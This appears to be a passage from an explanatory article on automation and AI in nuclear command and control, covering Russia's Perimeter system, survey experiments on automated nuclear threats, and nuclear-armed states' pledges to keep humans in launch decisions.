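Sunlit clouds could not have triggered Perimeter, because it needed signs of an actual explosion. In that respect it was safer than launching on a satellite warning. Former Soviet officials told *Wired* magazine in 2009 that it was also meant to restrain nervous leaders, who could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. The remaining danger was a coincidence, such as a nuclear accident and a communications failure during a crisis. The officers in the bunker would then have had to judge the situation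 without being able to reach their superiors, and they might have felt that the machine's output had already settled the matter. Russia appears to have kept the system, as the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs an equivalent automated system because new weapons, such as very fast missiles, leave a president too little time to respond. They say it would also convince enemies that a surprise attack could not succeed. Missiles on submarines already serve much the same purpose without letting a machine make any decision. An enemy could also try to hack an automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which Schneider and colleagues gave some teams a way to break into the other side's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams with that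 advantage launched a nuclear attack.

### Could automation make nuclear threats more believable?

Perimeter was defensive, but a government could also use automation to bully other countries. Threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are hard to make credible because carrying them out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up the chance to back down, which might make the threat more credible.

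Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop Again* with three preregistered survey experiments, one with British members of parliament and two with samples of the British public. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Estonia and warned NATO countries, including Britain, not to help. The researchers randomly varied whether the warning was a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat that humans would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

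Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. Automation added to the effect in all three experiments, but the researchers called this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), their later summary, reports the advantage of automated threats without that caution. Automation also had drawbacks for the side making the threat. Compared with a vague warning, an automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Members of the public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, while the politicians did not.

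Survey answers are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do when facing real missiles, and the experiments measured only how people react to such a system, not how well it would work. They do show why a government might be tempted to remove the human check on purpose, a temptation that better training for officers would not reduce.

### What have governments promised?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though this may mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine.

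The American commitment is among the most detailed. In its 2022 policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and advice, where an officer might only pass on a machine's conclusion. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not undermine the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use.

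In 2022, Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. That year it also joined France and the United States in a similar statement to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but sets no limits on the use of AI in warning or advice.

China made its clearest commitment in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement of principle did not cover the systems used to warn a leader that an attack was under way.

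Xi and President Donald Trump discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", his term for super intelligence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first standard covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions. No written statement contained the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

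An earlier agreement may prove more practical. In September 2026, China and the US agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could help if another faulty report sent forces towards a Chinese ship.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* urges every nuclear-armed country to examine how AI could make its systems fail. Safeguards could give officers direct access to sensor data, a minimum time to object and regular false-alarm drills.

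Other countries would find it hard to check that a government had kept its promise, because no instrument can measure whether an officer is free to disagree with a computer. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty, by contrast, could tell the banned SS-20 from a similar-looking permitted missile by measuring the neutrons from its warheads.
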